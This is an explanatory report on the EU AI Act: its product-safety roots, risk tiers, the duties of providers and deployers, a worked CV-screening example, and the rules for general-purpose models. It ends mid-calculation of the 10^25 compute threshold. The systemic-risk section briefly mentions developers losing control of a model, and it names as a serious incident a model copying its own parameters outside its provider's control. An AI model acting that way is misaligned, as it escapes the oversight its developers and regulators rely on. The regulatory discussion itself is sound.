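# The EU AI Act compared with US AI regulation, and its effects on European AI development

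## What is the EU AI Act, and what was it meant to do?

The EU AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties take effect in stages between February 2025 and August 2028. A company's duties depend mainly on how its AI will be used. The Act bans a short list of uses, places heavy duties on others, such as sorting job applications, and requires little more than disclosure from the makers of ordinary chatbots. Separate rules cover the large models on which many AI products run. Most AI falls outside these rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, still quotes an estimate from the drafting stage that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

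The AI Act is a "regulation", which in EU law means a statute that binds people, companies and governments in all 27 member states directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws first. A directive, the main alternative, sets goals that each country then writes into national law, so the results tend to differ. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal justified the choice of a regulation by the need for the same definitions, bans and risk categories across the EU.

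### Product-safety law as the template

Much of the Act's structure predates the debate about AI. An early legal analysis, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on the marketing of products. That decision is part of the New Legislative Framework, the current form of a method the EU has used since 1985 to regulate goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

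Under this method, the law sets broad essential requirements that a product must meet before it goes on sale. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write the technical detail into harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Toy law, for example, has one standard for trampolines and another for children's chemistry sets. A manufacturer may meet the law in another way, but if it follows the standard, authorities presume that the product complies. The manufacturer then carries out a check, called a conformity assessment, or has an outside body do it, before putting the CE mark on the product and selling it in any member state. National market surveillance authorities police products already on sale.

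The AI Act mostly works like product-safety law, which lets manufacturers make the first judgment about whether their products are safe, on the theory that whoever designed a product knows it best. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this approach as requiring firms to meet safety targets while letting them choose the measures. Medicines are regulated more strictly, because a public body such as the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug before anyone may sell it. Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems (AI systems in uses that the Act lists as able to harm health, safety or fundamental rights) need an outside assessor.

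The template had practical advantages. Companies were already building AI into machinery and medical devices, and the Commission wanted the existing safety check on those products to cover the AI too, so that companies wouldn't have to go through two procedures. Member states already had market surveillance authorities. The technology was also changing quickly. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act sets the results companies must achieve and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes, which are easier to change than a statute.

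The fit is worse for fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable should bear, but how much a hiring tool's results may differ between groups of applicants is partly a political question. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies the Act's repeated references to fundamental rights as its unusual feature within this family of laws. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the standards bodies to do "the real rule-making", and were uneasy because these bodies are private, consumer groups struggle to take part in their work, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over their standards. Providers can in theory interpret the law for themselves, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought following a standard would nearly always be cheaper and safer.

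The first weakness to show in the Act was the delay in its technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but they missed the August 2025 deadline. Without the standards, companies had no settled way to show that they complied with the Act, and in 2026 legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

### Two aims in one law

The Act has two purposes, according to its first recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. One is to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The other is to improve the internal market by setting uniform rules that let AI products cross borders freely.

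The case for protection starts with the fact that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says this makes unfair treatment hard to detect in areas such as hiring and public benefits. The Commission considers the protection that existing law gives in these areas to be too limited.

The Act's market aim also provides its main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which empowers the EU to align national laws for the sake of the internal market. In 2021 the European Commission warned that some member states were already considering their own AI rules. A software firm selling across Europe might have had to comply with many different sets of rules. Small firms would have suffered most, because much of the cost of compliance is the same however many customers a firm has. One set of rules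 lets a firm do the work once and sell to the whole EU. The Act therefore stops member states from adding restrictions on AI unless it specifically allows them. It does allow them to keep or pass laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

The European Commission also expects industry to benefit from greater trust, since customers and public authorities should buy more AI products if they believe the products are safe. This is harder to assess than the argument about fragmentation, because it depends on how buyers respond to rules that few of them will read. The effect could also vary by type of buyer, for example by increasing purchases among hospitals but not among advertisers.

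The Act reduces fragmentation by making AI rules uniform across EU countries, but companies still have to comply with other EU law. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies in full to personal data, apart from narrow provisions such as one on detecting bias. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts at least ten further EU instruments that may apply to an AI agent (software that takes actions as well as producing answers), depending on what the agent does. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had the opposite worry, that uniform rules would block legitimate national policies on AI.

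### From proposal to law

In 2019, shortly before becoming president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and formally proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to amend the text and agree on it.

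The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which works for exam-scoring software but not for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Such a model can write a poem or rank job applicants even if its maker intended neither. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out a version of this gap in 2021, writing that vendors could avoid the ban on manipulative systems by selling general-purpose tools for customers to reconfigure. Even so, the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* describes large language models as "late additions to the discussions".

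A dispute over rules for "foundation models", the usual name at the time for general-purpose models, nearly stopped the law from passing. At a meeting on 10 November 2023, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the planned rules to be withdrawn. Parliament's representatives walked out, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. France, Germany and Italy then set out their position in a joint paper. Rinke's Reuters report, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, quoted the paper's central claim that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish data sheets giving their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, as Agence Europe's *France, Germany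 and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported. Sanctions would come only later, if at all.

There was also an industrial motive. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that France and Germany feared strict rules could kill off Europe's own model developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The three governments' position was consistent with product-safety law, which regulates products according to their intended use. But a company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model is responsible for the tool, and it cannot document training data it never saw or test for faults nobody has told it about. Unless the developer has to give it the necessary information, the company may be unable to meet its obligations.

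The final talks began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023, and negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe. All providers of these models would have binding duties, with more for the most capable models, identified mainly by the computing power used to train them. The three governments failed to prevent binding rules, but part of their idea survived, because providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Negotiators argued over police use of AI into the last hours of the talks, which lasted 37 hours according to *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023). Breton, the EU commissioner who announced the deal, called the Act a "launchpad for EU startups", while Mistral had feared nearly the opposite.

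France stayed sceptical. Kroet (2024) reported in *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* that the outcome was in doubt until the very end when member states voted on the detailed text on 2 February 2024. The remaining steps went smoothly. European Sources Online lists Parliament's approval on 13 March, the Council's on 21 May and publication on 12 July, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

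### Providers, deployers, systems and models

The Act gives companies different duties depending on their place in the supply chain, so its definitions matter more than legal definitions usually do. For example, a French haulage company might buy a CV-screening tool from an Irish software firm, which built it on a Californian company's large language model.

The screening tool is an *AI system*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Inference is the key requirement. Systems that learn from data meet it, and so do older expert systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human specialists.

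The Californian company's product is a *general-purpose model*, meaning that it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can build it into their own products. A model is only a component, and it becomes a system once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

A *provider* develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. In the example, the Californian company is the provider of the model and the Irish firm is the provider of the screening tool. The haulage company is the *deployer*, because it uses the system in its work. If it had commissioned a tool and run it under its own name, it would have been both provider and deployer, with the duties of each. The applicants whose CVs go through the tool are "affected persons", and they have some rights, including a right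 to an explanation of certain decisions.

### Who is covered, and who is exempt

The Act applies to the Californian company even though it is based outside the EU. Under the current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers abroad when people use the system's output in the EU. If the haulage company hired a recruiter in Ohio who ran the CVs through a tool there and emailed back a shortlist, the Act would cover both the recruiter and the maker of the tool. Importers and distributors have duties too.

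The exemptions are fairly broad. The Act does not apply to:

- AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them;
- systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development;
- research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions;
- individuals using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

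The Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans, or are of a kind that requires disclosure, such as chatbots and deepfake generators. An open-source CV-screening tool is not exempt, for example, because screening job applicants is a high-risk use. Open-source general-purpose models have a separate, narrower exemption. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft, and the EU is to write equivalent requirements into the safety laws for those sectors.

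### Who enforces it

National authorities supervise most AI systems, including the Irish firm's screening tool and the haulage company's use of it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, alone supervises general-purpose models, so it would deal with the Californian company.

The AI Office also supervises some systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, makes it responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both, and for AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. If the Californian company launched its own screening tool, the AI Office would normally supervise it, unless a specialised national regulator already has the job. The haulage company would answer to national authorities in either case.

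The European Artificial Intelligence Board, with representatives of every member state, advises on how the Act is applied and tries to keep national authorities consistent with one another. The Act gives companies a uniform market only if all 27 countries apply it in roughly the same way, and some were slow even to appoint authorities to apply it. The European Parliament and Council cited these delays, along with the missing standards, as a reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

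## What does the Act require at each level of risk?

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels, which the European Commission draws as a pyramid. Banned practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems that require disclosure, and everything else. Some systems belong to two levels. If a bank uses a chatbot to assess loan applicants, the chatbot is high-risk, and customers must also be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The law firm Osborne Clarke's working copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the full wording with the 2026 amendments marked.

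### Banned practices

Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The Commission counts nine:

- manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that cause significant harm, for example by cloning a relative's voice to ask for an urgent bank transfer;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that causes significant harm, for example by steering people in heavy debt into ruinous loans;
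- social scoring, such as a council moving a family down the housing queue because of what they post online;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, such as flagging a teenager as a likely burglar because of his age and postcode;
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database, such as a search engine that identifies strangers from their holiday photos;
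- inferring emotions at work or in education, such as call-centre software that scores how cheerful employees sound, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, such as a shop camera that guesses customers' religion from their faces;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, such as scanning a shopping street for anyone with a criminal record;
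- generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, such as a "nudifier" app that undresses a colleague in a photo.

The ban on sexual images and abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, and the others since 2 February 2025.

Several of the bans are narrower than their names suggest. Police may still use live facial recognition to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. Crime prediction software is also lawful if it supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

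The ban on sexual images covers more than apps built to make them. A provider also breaks it if a system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. A general image generator could therefore fall under the ban. According to the law firm Cooley, systems already on the market are not exempt. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review of the Act's lists, concluded that the older bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover these systems, because the systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

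A system can also be lawful in one setting and banned in another. Emotion recognition, for instance, is generally high-risk, but an employer who uses it on staff breaks Article 5. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also describes in general terms how the high-risk and prohibited levels overlap.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system becomes high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of the use its provider intends for it.

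The product route covers goods regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the safety law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that guides a surgical robot is an example.

The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. Features that only assist users or improve performance no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally not count, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also moved machinery into the part of Annex I that contains cars and aircraft, where sectoral safety law applies instead of most of the AI Act.

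The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising emotions, but not simply confirming that someone is who they claim to be;
- critical infrastructure: safety components in digital networks, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity;
- education: deciding on admissions, marking work, choosing a student's level and detecting cheating in exams;
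- employment: targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring workers, and deciding on promotion or dismissal;
- essential services: deciding who gets public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls;
- policing: assessing who may become a victim or an offender, evaluating evidence, and lie detection;
- migration: assessing the risk that a traveller poses and helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications;
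- justice and democracy: helping judges to interpret facts and law, and influencing how people vote.

Some software in these areas does very little. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. At least one of four conditions must hold. The system:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by job reference number;
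- improves work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the language of a recruiter's report;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, such as alerting a school that a teacher has marked one class unusually harshly;
- does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

The exception never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health or behaviour. The exception depends on the system having little influence over decisions about people, and a recruiter will find it hard to ignore a score next to an applicant's name.

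Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in 2025, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form. Without registration, authorities would have trouble finding the providers who had exempted themselves.

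### What providers of high-risk systems must do

The provider has most of the duties, and must meet nearly all of them before selling the system. Osborne Clarke's text sets them out roughly in the order in which a company would tackle them:

1. *Risk management.* The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them through the design where it can. It tests the system against measures chosen in advance, and repeats the process throughout the system's life.
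2. *Data quality.* Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.
3. *Documentation.* A technical file shows how the system meets the requirements, and instructions tell deployers what it can and cannot do. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical file.
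4. *Logs.* The system records events automatically, so that somebody can later trace what happened. Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months.
5. *Human oversight.* The design must let a person understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It must also help that person to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
6. *Accuracy and security.* The system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions. It also needs protection against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data.
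7. *Quality management.* Written procedures cover design, testing, data, incident reports and who in the company is responsible for what. A small company's procedures can be simpler.
8. *Conformity assessment.* After this check, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which can be digital.
9. *Registration.* For most Annex III uses, the provider enters itself and the system in the EU database. Entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go on national registers.

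After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw the system if it does not comply. The provider must also keep the technical file for ten years. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

Many of these requirements use words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable". The Act sets no maximum error rate for a credit-scoring tool, for example, and does not quantify how representative its data must be. Providers will look to harmonised standards for these numbers, or at least for methods of setting them.

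Whether a system needs an outside check depends on its type. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit and policing, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Only the eighth, biometrics, may need a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to do these assessments. Providers of biometric systems can still do their own assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, usually with a notified body. Some of those laws let manufacturers do the assessment themselves if they follow harmonised standards, and manufacturers of products with AI keep that option if they also follow standards covering the AI requirements.

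A tool that ranks job applicants or predicts reoffending can therefore go on sale without an outside check. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside checks to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### What deployers must do

Organisations that use high-risk systems have fewer duties than providers. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and make sure any data they feed in is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on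 them. When a system in Annex III makes or assists decisions about people, the organisation using it must tell those people about it.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using an Annex III system. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any company that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and how they could be harmed. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

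The AI Office published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission will take comments until 15 January 2027. Most private employers do not have to do the assessment, although hiring is a high-risk use. For example, a public hospital that screens job applicants with AI has to assess in writing how the system could affect their fundamental rights, but a supermarket chain that does the same screening does not, even if it has ten times as many applicants.

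### Disclosure, and the large remainder

Article 50 addresses the risk that people will mistake an AI system for a person, or fabricated content for a real recording. It places some duties on providers and others on deployers.

Providers of chatbots and similar systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Systems that only help with standard editing, such as adjusting the brightness of a photo, are exempt from the marking requirement.

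Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass for real. If the work is obviously artistic or satirical, a discreet notice is enough. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, as at a newspaper whose editors check AI drafts. Anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.

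The Act imposes almost no duties on all other AI systems, such as spam filters, film recommendations and demand forecasting software. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support "AI literacy", meaning their staff's understanding of the systems they work with. The 2026 amendments clarify that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Companies can also sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

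### Dates and fines

The dates in Osborne Clarke's text, with the high-risk duties postponed, are now as follows.

| Rule | Who it binds | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Ban on sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
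| AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | Set by national law |
| General-purpose models | Providers of models | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | Providers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
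| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2030 at the latest | €15 million or 3% |

Giving false or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

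For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower amount, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000 for breaching the high-risk duties. Except for banned practices, the 2026 amendments extended this lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

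Skipping the fundamental rights impact assessment is not on the list of breaches that carry the €15 million fine. Member states have to set penalties for every kind of breach, so the penalty for skipping the assessment may differ from one country to another.

High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date or if they are intended for public authorities. According to Cooley, this exemption also covers new units of the same model sold later. This gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027, although software that needs frequent updates may soon lose the exemption.

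### A CV-screening tool, from design to complaint

Suppose the Irish software firm from the earlier example launches its CV-screening tool in January 2028. The tool reads applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and shows recruiters a ranked list.

Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. A tool that scores applicants on their likely performance is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because such scoring is profiling, and the exception for preparatory work in Article 6(3) never covers profiling. A simpler product that only copied names and qualifications from CVs into a standard form might qualify for the exception. Its provider would then have to document its reasoning and register the product, but would avoid the other high-risk duties.

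*Development.* The firm has trained the tool on past hiring decisions. In its risk assessment, it finds that the tool may mark down people with career gaps, which would hurt women who have taken time off to raise children. The firm tests for this and changes the scoring. To check for bias against ethnic minorities, it may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally protects strictly. Article 4a allows the firm to use such data if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The firm must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

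The firm also needs information that only the Californian supplier of its language model has, such as the model's known weaknesses. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the Irish firm needs. A small firm may struggle to get good terms from a much larger supplier, but the duty gives it a legal basis for asking.

Before selling the tool, the firm writes the technical file and the instructions, which state the tool's accuracy, and sets up quality management procedures. It carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no public authority looks at the tool before it goes on sale. The firm then signs the declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE mark and registers the tool.

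The French haulage company buys the tool to hire drivers. It trains a recruiter to oversee the tool and gives her the authority to overrule it. It tells applicants in the job advert that AI will help to assess them. If the company also uses the tool to choose which of its drivers to promote, it must first inform the workforce and its representatives. It does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private company that does not provide a public service.

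An experienced driver who spent three years caring for her children applies and is rejected the same evening. Under Article 86, she can ask the haulage company to explain clearly the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output that significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The company might reply that the tool gave her 41 points, partly because she lacked recent driving experience, and that the recruiter looked only at applicants with more than 60.

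She can also complain to the French market surveillance authority, as can anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle her to a ruling, the job or compensation. She would have to seek those under other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

Her complaint can still matter. She can learn little from one rejection about whether the tool is biased, but the authority can demand the technical file and the logs, and check how other applicants with career gaps fared. If the tool breaches the requirements, the Irish firm has to fix or withdraw it and inform its customers, and may have to pay a fine. The haulage company could also face a fine, for instance if the recruiter never had time to look at the applicants the tool had ranked low.

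If the same driver had applied in December 2026, she would have had none of these protections under the AI Act's high-risk rules and could have relied only on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### Does sorting by use track real risk?

The case for sorting by use is that the same technique can be harmless or harmful depending on what people do with it. A model that ranks films may have similar code to one that ranks asylum claims, but using the second can lead to somebody being sent back to a war zone. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Osborne Clarke's text of the Act requires it to weigh how severe the harm could be, whether people can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, and how easily the result could be reversed. These are sensible measures of risk, but they apply to categories of use, so a hiring tool that rejects thousands of people a week has the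 same legal classification as one that a small business uses twice a year.

Some evidence on how well the categories fit comes from the European Commission, which sorted 3,791 AI incidents for its 2026 review. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025 and came from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 10% concerned products in Annex I, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents. Two-thirds of these related to banned practices or to abuses that might deserve a ban, and one-third to the areas in Annex III.

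The high-risk uses in Annex III, which take up much of the Act's text, relate to only about a tenth of the reported incidents. This is weak evidence that the list is misdirected, because the database relies mostly on media reports from around the world. The media cover fake videos of politicians but may miss harms that the victims never discover, such as software wrongly rejecting a job applicant. The Commission also warned that the data was incomplete and unverified. The review is more useful for finding gaps. It led the Commission to identify sexual deepfakes as a possible gap in the bans, and it found many cases of political disinformation that Annex III does not clearly cover.

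Respondents to a consultation pointed out other gaps, and about a fifth of the 547 responses proposed additions to Annex III. The list covers credit scoring but does not clearly cover tenant screening, although losing a flat can do as much harm as losing a loan. It includes life and health insurance but not motor or home insurance. Respondents also raised debt collection and the software that telecoms and energy companies use to decide which customers to accept. One member state asked about therapy chatbots that their makers present as wellbeing tools. If such a chatbot counts as a medical device, it has to meet strict safety rules. Otherwise, the Act usually requires little more than disclosure that it is AI, unless it recognises emotions or manipulates its users.

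The Commission chose to monitor these uses for now, noting that the high-risk rules had not yet started to apply. Many member states also thought it was too early for changes. Waiting for evidence is reasonable while the existing list is untested, but it means some people will be harmed before the list grows. The Commission can add a use without new legislation only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. Adding a new area or a new ban requires a change in the law.

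Classifying systems by intended purpose still works poorly for general chatbots. If a small employer pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot not intended for hiring and asks for the best five, Article 25 appears to make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Few small employers will know this, and authorities would be unlikely to notice such use.

It is also unclear how many systems are high-risk. If 85% of AI systems face no requirements, as the Commission estimates, at most 15% fall into all the other levels combined. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft law. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not classify the other 40%, so the true share in that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.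 The sample was a selection of business uses, so these percentages are weak evidence about AI as a whole, and the final law differs from the draft. Still, the large unclear group suggests that many companies would need legal advice just to find out whether the main duties apply to them. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission was still writing them in May 2026.

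## How does the Act regulate general-purpose models?

Chapter V of the Act regulates general-purpose models themselves, regardless of how people later use them. These models have no single intended purpose, so the Act's risk levels alone would have left their providers with almost no duties.

This lets the Act require the Californian company in the earlier example to give the Irish firm the information it needs. It also lets the Act address dangers that have little to do with the uses in Annex III. For example, a model that is good at breaking into computer networks could do damage during testing, before anyone has built a product on it.

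In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains how it interprets these rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

### Which models count

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no measurable threshold, so the guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) typically takes about 10^23 operations, so the rules apply well beyond the largest developers.

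A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 operations, which is above the threshold, because it does one job. A model trained with less compute than the threshold is still covered if it is unusually versatile.

Firms that adapt somebody else's model rarely become model providers themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and even then the firm has to document only its own changes. If the Californian company used 9 × 10^24 operations to train its model, the Irish firm would become a provider only if it used more than 3 × 10^24 to retrain it. Tuning a model to read CVs would take a tiny fraction of that.

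### What every provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which has the text as amended in 2026, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- *Technical documentation.* The provider records how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The AI Office can ask for this file at any time.
- *Information for firms that build on the model.* These firms must receive enough to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
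- *A copyright policy.* EU law lets copyright holders opt out of having their works mined for data. The provider needs a policy for detecting and respecting these opt-outs.
- *A summary of the training content.* The provider publishes this, using a template from the AI Office.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before they offer the model there.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some obligations. If anyone may freely use, change and share a model, and its parameters and architecture are public, the provider does not need the technical file, the information for other firms or an EU representative. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory, which makes sense because an author can learn very little from a model's parameters about whether her novels were in the training data.

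The Irish firm may still get less information than it wants, because the Californian company can protect its trade secrets. If the documentation has too little detail to be useful, the firm can complain to the AI Office, but this could harm its relationship with a supplier it depends on.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples might include a model helping someone develop a biological weapon, or developers losing control of a model.

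Article 55 sets additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do dangerous things. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and the computers they run on against theft and misuse. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

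These duties start earlier than duties under product-safety law usually do. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run and expects the provider to keep assessing risks from then on. It also counts major cybersecurity breaches as "serious incidents", including cases where a model copies its own parameters to a location outside the provider's control.

As with the high-risk rules, much depends on how words like "adequate" are interpreted. Article 55 sets no test score above which a model is too dangerous to sell, so the provider makes the first judgment, and the AI Office can challenge it.

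### The 10^25 threshold

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish before anyone has used the model, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took a total of more than 10^25 operations.

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

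training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

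which is 10% below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would need about 1.02 × 10^25 and would be just above it.

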